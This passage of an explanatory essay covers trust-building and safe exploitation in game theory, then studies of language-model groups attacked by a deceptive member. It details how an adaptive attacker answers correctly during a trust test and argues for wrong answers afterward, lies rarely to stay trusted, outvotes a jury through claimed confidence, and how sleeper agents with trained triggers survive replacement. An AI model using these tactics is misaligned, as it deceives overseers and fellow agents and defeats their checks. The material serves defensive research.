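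The later *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) looks instead at the most efficient arrangements. Here too the partners generally start small, but good and bad types separate quickly. Good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first, because a bad partner can take only the small first stake, while a good one brings years of cooperation at full stakes. Suppose a partner has a 95% chance of being bad, and cooperation with a good partner would be worth $1,000. Risking $1 to find out is still worthwhile, because the expected gain is $50 and the expected loss is 95 cents.

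How well rising stakes separate honest partners from deceivers depends on how fast the stakes rise. Suppose a deceiver can steal the whole stake once, and the dealings again have a 10% chance of ending after each deal. If the stakes start at $10 and grow by 10% each time, a theft one deal later is worth 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times as much as a theft now. The deceiver gains nothing by waiting, so it takes the $10 and exposes itself. If the stakes double each time instead, a theft one deal later is worth 1.8 times as much, so the deceiver behaves perfectly until the stakes stop growing. If they stop at $1,000, which takes seven steps, the expected value of its plan at the outset is about $478.

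In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) applied the same idea to a prisoner's dilemma that people played twice. They assumed that some people, but not all, will cooperate if their partner is likely enough to cooperate too. Players should then cooperate more when the stakes are larger in the second round than in the first, but not too much larger. In some conditions of the experiment, the players chose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds.

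Slow growth is expensive for honest partners. If stakes start at $10 and grow 10% per deal, they take 49 increases to pass $1,000. The partners do about $10,600 of business over the first 49 deals, when they could have done $49,000 at $1,000 per deal. The method also works only if the deceiver is too impatient to wait for larger stakes. A deceiver that is sure the dealings will continue, and doesn't mind waiting, gains 10% by holding off for one more deal, so it will hold off until the stakes stop growing. Exposure also doesn't hurt a deceiver much if it can return under a new name and collect another $10.

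### Risking only what the opponent has already lost

All of these calculations need an estimate of how common or how patient deceivers are. Research on games such as poker has produced a rule that needs neither. It applies to *two-player zero-sum games*, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result, called the *value of the game*, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move with probability one third guarantees an average of zero.

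The guaranteed strategy is a form of fixed caution, and it wins less than it could against weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, it only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock. Switching to paper would win every round, but the opponent may have played rock on purpose to provoke the switch, and can then turn to scissors.

This trade-off is unavoidable in a single round. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) works it out for matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. Suppose that player believes the other will show heads. Playing half and half earns 0 on average, one point less than the best reply, whether the belief is right or wrong. Playing heads falls zero points short if the belief is right and two points short if it is wrong. For the best mixtures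 in between, the two shortfalls add up to two, so relying more on the belief gains as much if it is right as it loses if it is wrong.

Repetition changes this, because a player can risk what it has gained from an opponent's earlier mistakes. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured that a player can't exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. Their later paper, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), disproved this. It calls a mistake a *gift* if it lowers the opponent's payoff even against a strategy that guarantees the player the value of the game. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock isn't a gift, because every strategy does equally well against an equal mix of the three moves. A player therefore never receives a gift and can never safely depart from the equal mix.

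Their main rule, "risk what you've won in expectation", works as follows:

1. Start with a budget of zero.
2. Estimate how the opponent plays.
3. Find all strategies whose worst possible average result is below the value of the game by no more than the budget. Play the one that does best against the estimate.
4. When the opponent has moved, work out what the chosen strategy earns on average against that move. Subtract the value of the game and add the difference, which may be negative, to the budget.
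5. Go back to step 2.

To see the rule at work, add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that only the opponent can make. It can forfeit, which pays the agent half a point whatever the agent does. Forfeiting is a gift. Suppose the agent suspects from the first round on that the opponent favours rock:

| Round | Budget | Agent's strategy | Opponent's move | Average payoff | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
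| 1 | 0 | Equal mix | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Equal mix | Forfeit | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Paper 3/4, rock 1/4 | Rock | +0.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | Paper 7/12, rock 4/12, scissors 1/12 | Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Equal mix | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

The opponent set a trap by giving away half a point, letting the agent win more with paper, and then no longer playing rock. The trap gained the opponent nothing, because the agent's average payoffs over the six rounds add up to zero, which is what the equal mix guaranteed. If the opponent had kept playing rock, the agent would have won a full point in every round from the fourth on.

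The budget is a running total of what the agent has earned above the value of the game. The agent never chooses a strategy that could lose more than the budget on average, so the budget can't fall below zero. The agent has therefore earned at least the guaranteed amount.

The budget has to count average payoffs rather than actual winnings, because winnings include luck. Suppose the agent plays the equal mix in the first round of ordinary rock-paper-scissors and, if it wins a point, risks that point in the second. It wins a third of the time. If it then plays paper, an opponent that predicts this can play scissors and take the point back. Otherwise the agent stays with the equal mix and breaks even on average in the second round. The first round also averages zero, so over the two rounds the agent loses an average of a third of a point to an opponent that never made a mistake.

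### Tests against an opponent that turns

Ganzfried and Sandholm tried their rules against four types of opponent in simplified poker. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) tested slightly adapted versions of the rules against the same types. Real poker is too large for anyone to calculate the guaranteed strategy exactly, so these versions guarantee the worst-case result of whatever approximate strategy the player starts with.

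One test game was a version of Kuhn poker in which each player gets a single card and can choose from four bet sizes. The first player is at a disadvantage and can guarantee only −0.056 per hand. Jeary and Turrini had the agent play first in matches of 1,000 hands and repeated each match 40,000 times. The opponent that most resembles a patient deceiver played randomly for 100 hands, then made the best possible reply to the agent for the remaining 900.

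| Agent's rule | Random opponent | Random for 100 hands, then best reply | Opponent close to perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy | 0.239 | −0.018 | −0.056 |
| Risk whatever has been won | 0.583 | 0.002 | −0.056 |
| Wait until the budget covers full exploitation | 0.445 | −0.007 | −0.055 |
| Save the exploitation for the end | 0.321 | −0.029 | −0.056 |

Risking winnings straight away more than doubled the profit against the random opponent. It also did best against the opponent that played badly at first and then stopped making mistakes. The agent made its gains during the bad play and became careful again once the budget ran out. Saving the exploitation for the end did worse than never exploiting, because by then the opponent was no longer making mistakes. Jeary and Turrini note that the original version of that rule had the same weakness.

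The test favored the adaptive rules in one respect, because a hundred hands of random play gave them far more to exploit than a careful deceiver would. Against the nearly perfect opponent, which gave them almost nothing to exploit, the adaptive rules earned practically the same as the fixed strategy, which is all they are guaranteed to do in such a case.

Some newer methods let the agent risk a limited amount from the start instead of making it wait for gifts. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies such a limit to every strategy the agent plays, including moves it makes only to learn about the opponent. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, separate the evidence about the opponent from the limit on risk. Their agent treats a habit as a weakness only when the statistics clearly distinguish it from sound play,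 and even then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. It then builds a strategy against that weakness and calculates how much a perfect opponent could win from it. If that amount exceeds the limit, the agent discards the strategy before playing a hand with it.

With this check, an agent that misjudges its opponent can lose profit but can't increase its risk beyond the budget. In Leduc hold'em, another small poker game, Li and Huang compared this agent with one that used the same evidence but simply mixed a full counter-strategy into its normal play. The mixing agent could lose 2.04 chips per hand to a perfect opponent, 13.6 times the budget of 0.15. Across three games, the strategies that passed the check stayed within budget in all 36,000 hands the researchers audited.

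However, a fixed allowance protects the agent less than an earned one. At 0.15 chips per hand, a perfect opponent could win an average of 120 chips over an 800-hand match, whereas the 2015 rule would allow no average loss relative to the guarantee. The fixed allowance lets the agent respond faster, since it can act on a weakness that produces no gifts.

### Limits of the theorem

The first limit is that most dealings between agents aren't zero-sum. The budget calculation would still work, because it assumes the worst about the opponent whatever the opponent wants, but there is less reason to use the guaranteed amount as the standard. *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that a player in a two-player zero-sum game can't expect more than the value of the game against a rational opponent. That argument fails when both sides can gain or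 there are more than two players. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the guaranteed amount is what each player gets when both cheat, which is less than each would get if both cooperated.

How much the purchasing agent can risk depends on the standard it measures itself against. If its guaranteed strategy is to check every deal, a checked deal earns exactly the guaranteed amount, so the budget stays at zero and the agent can never skip a check. It could instead compare itself with an agent that does all the work alone. Suppose outside help is worth $10 per deal, or $8 after paying for a check. After 13 checked deals the budget is $104, and the agent can risk $100 on an unchecked one.

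If the counterpart betrays the agent, the agent has $4 left. It goes back to checking and can take another risk 12 deals later. A confidence trickster could repeat this forever without leaving the agent worse off than if it had worked alone, but the agent would gain almost nothing from the arrangement, whereas checking every deal would have earned it $8 per deal.

Others have designed methods for games in which the players' interests partly overlap. Damer and Gini let an agent set its confidence in its prediction of the opponent separately from the risk it will tolerate, and look for a strategy that still performs acceptably if the opponent responds in its own best interest. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) assumes that each opponent follows its predicted behaviour with a chosen probability and otherwise plays its best response. The approach extends to several players, but somebody has to choose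 the probability, so the problem of estimating trustworthiness remains.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the payoffs. A card game has a complete list of possible outcomes, but a delegator may believe that an unchecked deal can cost at most $100 when the counterpart's access to a payment account would let it take $10,000. The budget is then a hundred times too small for the risk. Similarly, if the counterpart delivers bad work that looks good, the agent adds a gift to its budget when it should have subtracted a loss. In poker, Jeary and Turrini's version guards against overcounting by assuming that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation that didn't come up.

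In *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), a player that sees only its own payoffs can still keep its total shortfall against the guaranteed strategy below a constant and, over time, do nearly as well as the best single strategy. The main condition is that the guaranteed strategy uses every available move now and then, which is reasonable in rock-paper-scissors but not when one of the moves is handing over the account password.

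### Losses that past gains cannot repay

The theorem also treats all gains and losses as amounts that can cancel out, which fails when a betrayal is irreversible. A delegator that has saved $1,000 on checks can absorb a $1,000 theft, but no amount of saved time can make a leaked medical record private again, recover a file whose only copy was deleted, or undo an injury. Gains also don't offset losses if they go to different people, as when a company saves on checks and its customers lose their data.

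Even a purely financial loss can be irreversible if it ends the game. At the earlier odds, with 50 deals to come and a possible loss of $1,000, relaxing has an expected gain of $95 and an expected loss of $50, so it is the better choice under the formula. But if the delegator has only $500 in reserve, it is accepting a 5% chance of bankruptcy to save at most $100. If it makes the same decision with ten unrelated counterparts, the chance that at least one is a deceiver is 40%. The expected gain still exceeds the expected loss, but a bankrupt delegator can't play the remaining rounds that would have made up for the loss.

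A designer can deal with this by having the agent first rule out every option that would let the counterpart cause irreversible harm, whatever the counterpart's record. The agent then uses the budget to choose among the remaining options. The robots' safety rule was similar, in that trust changed how fast a robot approached but did not move the boundary. The designer has to list the irreversible harms, and a deceiver will look for one that isn't on the list.

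### Selfish agents with a future to lose

So far we have assumed that a deceiver will cheat sooner or later. Many selfish agents never would, because honest business is worth more to them. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) gave this argument its standard form.

Their subject is an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a newcomer costs the firm money. In the last round it has nobody left to frighten, so it won't fight. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the second-to-last round would frighten nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The reasoning fails if competitors think there is a small chance that the firm is of a kind that always fights. A firm that dislikes fighting then has a reason to imitate that kind, because the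 imitation keeps competitors away.

In Kreps and Wilson's example, a newcomer gains b if the firm lets it in and loses 1 − b if the firm fights. Newcomers stay out as long as the probability that the firm always fights is above bⁿ, where n is the number of rounds left. With b at one half and a probability of 5%, they stay out until four rounds remain, whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand.

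Honesty can work in the same way. A selfish counterpart that others might take for an honest one will protect that impression while it has enough business ahead. Suppose it earns $5 on each honest deal and could steal $100 once, but would then lose all future business. Stealing is more profitable only if it expects fewer than 20 further deals. With ten deals left, the delegator can keep it honest by leaving less than $50 within its reach. This is much stricter than the $380 that the odds allowed over ten deals, but it removes the selfish deceiver's reason to steal. The $380 limit only ensures that the delegator's gains from other counterparts cover its losses to the 5% who steal.

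Both limits shrink as the end approaches, and just before a known last deal no future business is left to protect. On eBay, sellers received more complaints than usual shortly before they left. A delegator can reduce the effect by not announcing which deal will be the last, but it can't stop a counterpart from planning its own exit.

This discipline also works only if somebody discovers the betrayal, the culprit can't return under another name, and the culprit wants future business. A hostile agent may not want it, and then the delegator can use only the first set of odds, with q replaced by the share of hostile agents in the population.

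## Language models in discussion: trust earned in a test period and then abused

In a discussion between language models, one model can persuade another to abandon a right answer. An agent's safety margin here is its resistance to persuasion. Trust reduces that margin because an agent that gives more weight to another's opinion changes its own more easily. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested whether a group can protect itself by weighting each member's opinion by its past accuracy. One of their attackers answers correctly while the group is testing it and argues for wrong answers afterwards, a form of patient deception also found in game theory.

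### One agent defends a wrong answer

In the experiments, groups of four, six or eight language models discuss a multiple-choice question with five options. Each model first answers alone and gives a probability for each option. In each of ten further rounds, it reads its neighbours' answers and arguments and revises its probabilities. One model is the attacker, which is instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong option as its own view and rebut any model that disagrees.

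The researchers used 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a user's request. In one of the software questions, a user wants to send an urgent text message and check the balance of a messaging account. The right tool is called SMS_v2, and all five honest agents choose it at first. The attacker argues for a tool called petFood, claiming that the obvious name is a trap and that petFood is the internal name of the real messaging tool. One honest agent accepts this in the first round and the other four in the second, and all five still choose petFood at the end. The agents see only the names of the tools, so none of them can check the claim.

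Abedini and colleagues measure the attack success rate on the questions that every honest agent gets right by the last round when there is no attacker. The rate is the share of the honest agents' answers to these questions that start right and end wrong once the attacker joins.

The attack success rate depends heavily on the attacker's position in the group. In a star, one central agent talks to all the others, and they talk only to it. Across six models, the attack success rate averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the centre of a star and 0.24 with the attacker at the edge. It averaged 0.33 in fully connected groups, where every agent talks to every other agent.

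### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

To explain these results, the researchers use a model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In its standard form, which *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets out, an agent's new opinion is a mixture of its neighbours' current opinions and its own first opinion. Its stubbornness is the share that the first opinion keeps. Abedini and colleagues add the agent's current opinion to the mixture:

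new opinion = γ × first opinion + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions]

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness and α is its reluctance to move from its current opinion. The weights an agent gives its neighbours add up to 1. If γ is 0.3 and α is 0, an agent that first gave the right answer a probability of 90%, and whose neighbours now average 40%, moves to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%.

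If everyone keeps updating like this, opinions settle. Each agent's final opinion is then a mixture of its own first opinion and its neighbours' final opinions. The neighbours' share is

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

In the example, ψ is 0.7. If the honest agents have no attachment to their first opinions, ψ is 1, and a single attacker that never changes its mind eventually persuades everyone, however little weight they give it.

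The language models exchange text and don't calculate the equation themselves. The researchers fitted it afterwards to the probabilities that the models reported. It fitted well for such a simple equation, accounting for 85% to 98% of the variation in opinions, depending on the language model and the set of questions. When the researchers fitted it only to the earlier rounds, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

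### How much weight the attacker needs

Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker takes over when its opinion makes up more than half of the group's average final opinion. In a fully connected group of N agents, this happens when the weight w that each honest agent gives the attacker satisfies

w > ((N − 2)/N) × ((1 − ψ)/ψ)

With six agents and ψ = 0.7, the threshold is (4/6) × (0.3/0.7), or 0.286. If an honest agent gives its five neighbours equal weight, the attacker gets 0.2 and can't take over.

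Now suppose the group tests each agent and sets the weights in proportion to the square of each agent's accuracy. The attacker answers every test question correctly and gets a trust score of 1. The honest agents get 75% right, so each scores 0.75², or 0.5625. Each honest agent has the attacker and four honest agents as neighbours, so the attacker's weight is 1/(1 + 4 × 0.5625), or about 0.31, which is above the threshold.

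If the accuracies weren't squared, the attacker's weight in this example would be 1/(1 + 4 × 0.75), or 0.25, and it would fall short. The researchers square them to widen the gap between reliable and unreliable agents, but this also widens the gap between honest agents and a more accurate attacker.

The size of the group matters too (ψ is again 0.7 and honest agents again score 75%):

| Agents | Takeover threshold | Attacker's weight if all are equal | Attacker's weight after a perfect test |
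|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The attacker takes over a group of four without any test, but can't take over a group of eight even with a perfect score.

An attacker doesn't need to take over to change the group's answer, because the honest agents' remaining belief is spread over several options. Suppose all five honest agents start with a probability of 60% for the right answer and 10% for each of the others. Their final opinions are:

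| Attacker's weight | Right answer | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 41% | 39% |
| 0.31 | 35% | 48% |

The right answer wins narrowly when the agents have equal weights, but it loses to the attacker's answer when the weights reflect the test period. If the honest agents had started at 90%, the right answer would have won in both cases, so misplaced trust is most dangerous on questions the group already finds hard.

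Other researchers have found gaps in the model. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that the model keeps every opinion within the range of the initial ones. If every agent starts between 60% and 70% sure, a discussion can't leave them 90% sure, although good arguments might well do that. This limit matters less when modeling the attack, because the attacker starts out certain of the wrong option and honest agents can move all the way toward it. According to *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), the model also leaves out biases that language models acquire in training and the extra weight that agents give to those who already agree with them.

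*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers, shows that stubbornness and influence change with the question. It studies how an agent's influence depends on its confidence, on how confident it appears to others and on how far the others agree with it at the start. A value of ψ fitted to one set of questions may therefore be wrong for the next. The threshold is useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect, but a designer shouldn't treat 0.286 as a safe limit.

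### Three ways to set the weights

In the experiment, the owner of the system scores all the agents centrally, using questions to which it knows the answers. It counts only the answer that each agent gives before the discussion starts, so a good agent doesn't lose trust because somebody misled it later. Abedini and colleagues compare three schemes:

- **Frozen test scores.** The agents answer ten test questions. Each agent's trust score is its squared accuracy, and it never changes afterwards.
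- **Random updates.** Every agent starts at 0.5. The owner checks the answers to a random 20% of the real questions and adjusts the scores after each check.
- **Both.** The test sets the first scores, and random checks adjust them.

The owner adjusts the agent's score gradually. After each check, it calculates the gap between the agent's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the agent's current score. It then updates a running average of these gaps, weighting the new gap at 20% and the old average at 80%, and adds 0.4 times the updated average to the score. If an agent with a score of 1 fails its first check, its score drops only to 0.92.

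The trust scores then appear in the discussion next to each agent's message. Every agent has instructions to rank the others by trust and let the highest-ranked ones dominate its decision, even when the majority disagrees.

### What the tests found

The researchers ran the schemes with five language models. A static attacker argues for wrong answers from the beginning, including in the test. An adaptive attacker knows when the test takes place, answers it correctly and attacks afterwards. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over the three layouts and both sets of questions:

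| Model | Static: no scheme | Static: random updates | Static: frozen test | Adaptive: frozen test | Adaptive: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
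| Average | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

Frozen test scores work very well against the static attacker. The attacker fails the test, so its trust score is close to 0 and the other agents largely ignore it. With GPT-5 mini, the attack success rate falls from 0.19 to 0.02. Random updates take longer to identify the attacker but work nearly as well with most models. The exception is MiniMax-M2.5, where random updates raised the rate from 0.10 to 0.16, although Abedini and colleagues write that the rate fell in all the models they tested.

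Against the adaptive attacker, frozen trust scores are much worse than no trust scores. The rate rises to 0.83 with GPT-5 mini and to 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, the model that resisted best without them.

The increase is far larger than the rise in the attacker's weight from 0.2 to 0.31 would account for. The likely reason is the instruction to let the highest-ranked agents dominate. An attacker with a perfect test score ranks first or ties for first, so an agent that follows this instruction may give the attacker nearly all the weight. This could also explain why GPT-OSS-120B went from the safest of the five to the least safe, if it follows such instructions closely. The experiment didn't test a scheme that gave agents influence strictly in proportion to trust, or one that limited how much influence a single agent could have, and either might have failed less badly.

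The instructions probably also explain why trust scores helped GPT-5 mini when the attacker was at the centre of a star, which the model doesn't predict. There the attacker is everyone's only neighbour, so its weight is 1 whatever its trust score, and in theory trust weights can't help. But GPT-5 mini's rate averaged 0.02 over the three layouts, so it was at most about 0.07 with the attacker at the centre, compared with 0.39 without a scheme. When agents saw that their only neighbour had a very low score, they apparently relied on their own judgment instead, which in the model's terms means that the trust score lowered ψ as well as w.

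### Does the combined scheme hold?

Abedini and colleagues conclude that trust scores still protect the group against an adaptive attacker if their owner keeps updating them. The combined scheme repairs most of the damage from frozen scores. With Qwen3-235B, for example, it lowers the rate from 0.61 to 0.08.

But the better comparison is with no scheme, since an owner can always choose to have none, and an attacker gains nothing from good test answers if there is no test. Compared with no scheme, the combined scheme helps with Ministral and Qwen3-235B but makes matters worse with the other three models. The rate rises from 0.19 to 0.35 with GPT-5 mini, from 0.09 to 0.15 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.10 to 0.17 with MiniMax-M2.5. The average over the five models is 0.22 with or without the scheme. The researchers acknowledge the result for GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, but the revised abstract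 of *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, still reports improved robustness against takeovers.

The baselines are somewhat uncertain. More detailed results in the paper, for groups of six with apparently the same settings, average 0.67 for Ministral instead of 0.49, and 0.12 for both GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5. The same three models would still be worse off with these baselines.

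The slow adjustment explains much of the remaining damage. Suppose the attacker leaves the test with a score of 1 and then answers every question wrongly, while an honest agent continues to get 75% right:

| Checks after the test | Attacker's score | Honest agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The attacker ranks above the honest agent until the third check, which comes after about 15 questions because the owner checks one question in five. We can roughly estimate the attack success rate by assuming that the attacker does as well in the first 15 of 100 questions as it did against frozen scores, and after that only as well as a static attacker did against random updates. For GPT-OSS-120B, the estimate is 0.16 and the observed rate was 0.15. For three of the other models, the estimate is also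 within 0.06 of the observed rate. For GPT-5 mini, the estimate is 0.14 but the observed rate was 0.35, so the attacker must have stayed influential for longer there.

If most of the damage comes just after the test, an owner could reduce it by checking more often in that period or by reacting more strongly to the first failure. But a strong reaction would also punish honest agents, which get a quarter of the questions wrong in this example.

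Whether to use a test depends on what share of attackers are adaptive. With GPT-5 mini, frozen scores reduce the rate by 0.17 against a static attacker and increase it by 0.64 against an adaptive one, so they are worthwhile only if fewer than about 21% of attackers are adaptive. The limit is about 8% for GPT-OSS-120B and about 49% for Ministral, which does badly without any scheme.

### Waiting without knowing when the test is

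Abedini and colleagues call their adaptive attacker a worst case, because in a real network nobody would tell an agent when the test takes place. But if the test always comes first, an attacker doesn't need to be told. It can answer correctly until the test is certain to be over, which only delays the attack. An agent with a hidden trigger would pass without any information about the test, because it behaves normally until a particular signal appears.

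A patient attacker would also defeat random updates used alone. Abedini and colleagues consider this scheme naturally robust to the adaptive attack because it has no test period to exploit, but they didn't test it against an adaptive attacker. Under their formula, an agent that starts with a score of 0.5 and passes six checks in a row reaches 0.96, which takes about 30 questions at one check in five. An honest agent with 75% accuracy would average about 0.73 by then. When the attacker starts to lie, its first failed check would lower its score only from 0.96 to 0.95, because the running average still includes its earlier gains.

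Unlike a fixed test, random checks prevent the attacker from knowing which lies are safe. This helps most against an attacker that lies all the time. If the attacker lies about only one question, the owner has an 80% chance of never checking it. If the owner does check it and the attacker passes the following checks, the attacker's score drops from 1 to about 0.81 before recovering, which is still above the roughly 0.75 where an honest agent's score settles. An attacker that lies about one question in ten has 90% accuracy and can remain the most trusted member of the group indefinitely. The researchers recognise that an attacker might care about only a few decisions, but they leave this case open.

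All three schemes measure accuracy, which is a poor measure of honesty when the attacker is at least as capable as the others. The attacker in the experiment had the same abilities as the honest agents but scored higher because it knew when to try to answer correctly. Capping trust scores at the level an ordinary honest agent achieves would remove this advantage. In the example with six agents, a cap of 0.5625 would bring the attacker's weight back to 0.2, but the group could no longer give extra weight to a member that really is better.

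### The owner needs known answers

The schemes also require the owner to know the right answers to some of the questions. For 100 real questions, the combined scheme needs 10 known answers for the test and about 20 for the random checks. The questions used for these must resemble the others closely enough that an attacker can't recognise them. Meeting these requirements is realistic where answers become known later, as with forecasts or programs that people go on to run. It is harder for advice or planning, where people may never agree on the right answer.

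The scheme also assumes a central owner. Abedini and colleagues note that this departs from the open networks they start from, in which no single party is in charge. The owner keeps each agent's score secret from that agent, but each agent sees the scores of those that send it messages. Two cooperating attackers could therefore tell each other their scores and time their attacks accordingly, much as the attackers in the vehicle simulations did by monitoring their own scores.

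Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, tested a similar trick without known answers. In their experiment, ten agents wrote programs for the same 100 tasks, and a voting method combined their proposals into a final program. Three of the agents behaved well for the first 30 tasks and attacked in all the remaining ones. After every task, a small language model estimated the quality of each proposal, and the trust-based methods used these estimates to update their scores. The researchers repeated the test with four different choices of attackers:

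| Method | Tasks solved without an attack | Tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 83% | 45–48% |
| Beta rule | 79% | 75–80% |
| EigenTrust | 79% | 78–81% |
| TrueSkill, a rating system for game players | 77% | 51–79% |
| MiniRep | 79% | 81–82% |

Most of the trust scores protected the group here, even though the attackers had 30 tasks to build up trust. With equal voting, the group lost more than half of the 70 tasks under attack. TrueSkill did almost as badly in one case, so continual updates aren't always enough. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 tasks, so differences of two or three percentage points are weak evidence.

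The most important difference from the earlier experiment is probably that these agents didn't talk to each other, so an attacker could submit a bad program but couldn't persuade honest agents to change theirs. The scores also changed after every task instead of after one task in five. The evidence behind them was weak, since the small model rated only about 31% of the attackers' programs as low quality, compared with 6% of the other programs. This suggests that frequent, unreliable evidence can expose a change in behaviour sooner than occasional, perfect evidence, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

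MiniRep, the researchers' own method, also examines each new proposal before counting the vote, whatever the agent's record. An agent with an excellent record can therefore lose its influence on the current task. But if its proposal passes the examination, a high trust score still gives that proposal more weight.

### Making honest agents harder to persuade

An owner can also make every agent more resistant to persuasion, however trustworthy the other agents seem. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this lowers ψ. With six agents, lowering ψ from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the takeover threshold from 0.286 to 0.667, which the attacker in the example couldn't reach even with a perfect test. When Abedini and colleagues instructed honest agents to be more stubborn and more persuasive, the attack success rate generally fell. Ministral, the smallest model, improved only slightly, perhaps because it had trouble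 following the instructions.

Training may work better than instructions. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an attacker that had learned to persuade reduced a debating group's accuracy from 69% to 25%. Existing methods of limiting a dishonest member's influence helped only partly. The attack lost most of its effect when the researchers used such debates to train the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without the attacker.

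This is a form of fixed caution, and an agent that resists bad arguments may also resist good ones. Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn groups find it harder to agree, and that a stubborn but less capable honest agent can pull the others toward its mistakes. Discussion is meant to let agents correct each other, but at ψ = 0 they would do no better than if they had each answered alone and then voted.

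## Language-model teams that isolate an agent after it turns

A team of language models can also remove a member that starts to attack. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this without human help. The system is meant to counter *sleeper agents*, deceptive agents that work normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular kind of request.

DynaTrust screens every message, no matter how trusted the sender is, but the sender's trust level affects how many bad acts it takes for the team to cut that agent off.

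### From a suspicious message to a replacement

When one agent sends another an instruction, DynaTrust goes through these steps:

1. A small language model screens the instruction. If it is confident that the instruction is harmless, the instruction goes straight through.
2. Any other instruction goes to a jury of agents with relevant roles and sufficient trust scores. Each juror estimates the risk from 0 to 1 and states how confident it is. An estimate above a strict threshold, such as 0.85, is a vote to block.
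3. The system multiplies each juror's trust score by its confidence to get the weight of its vote, then passes or blocks the instruction.
4. The result raises or lowers the sender's trust score.
5. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts all the sender's connections and starts a copy with the same role and abilities but none of its memory.

A deceiver can exploit the jury because jurors report their own confidence. Suppose two honest jurors with trust scores of 0.9 vote to block but are only 50% confident. Their votes have a combined weight of 0.9. A deceiver with a score of 1 that claims to be certain has a weight of 1 and outvotes them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury works only if most of its members are honest, but in this example one dishonest juror in three is enough to decide the vote.

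The clean copy helps if the problem was in the agent's memory, for instance because it had read malicious text. If somebody trained the trigger into the model itself, a copy that runs on the same model still has the trigger, and the defence has given the attacker a new, high score. The tests don't cover this case, because a separate language model wrote the attacks that the sleeper agents sent.

### The price of a bad act

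In its simplest form, the trust score is

trust score = good acts / (good acts + Ψ × bad acts)

Here Ψ is the number of good acts that one bad act cancels. An agent without any bad acts has a score of 1. Li and colleagues say that Ψ should be much greater than 1, but they don't give the value they used. The choice makes a large difference:

| | Ψ = 10 | Ψ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 20 good acts and one bad one | 0.67 | 0.29 |
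| Bad acts needed for isolation after 20 good ones | 5 | 1 |
| Bad acts needed for isolation after 200 good ones | 47 | 10 |
| Share of bad acts an agent can keep up indefinitely | 18.9% | 4.5% |
| Chance that an honest agent's first error isolates it, if 2% of its acts are errors | 10% | 36% |

With Ψ = 50, one bad act is enough to isolate an agent with 20 good ones, but an honest agent is also isolated if it errs once in its first 22 acts. Even an agent that never errs could be isolated, because DynaTrust wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks in the tests. Wrongly isolating an agent harms the team less than wrongly banning a seller harms a market, because a copy takes over the agent's role. But the copy starts without the agent's memory, which may hold hours of useful work.

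A high Ψ also protects less as the record grows. After 1,000 good acts, it takes 47 bad ones to isolate an agent even with Ψ = 50. Discounting old evidence, as the intersection scheme does, would prevent this. With the forgetting factor of 0.985 that Nipu and colleagues use in their simulation of a sleeper agent, an agent could never have credit for more than about 67 good acts, and the fourth bad act in a row would isolate it.

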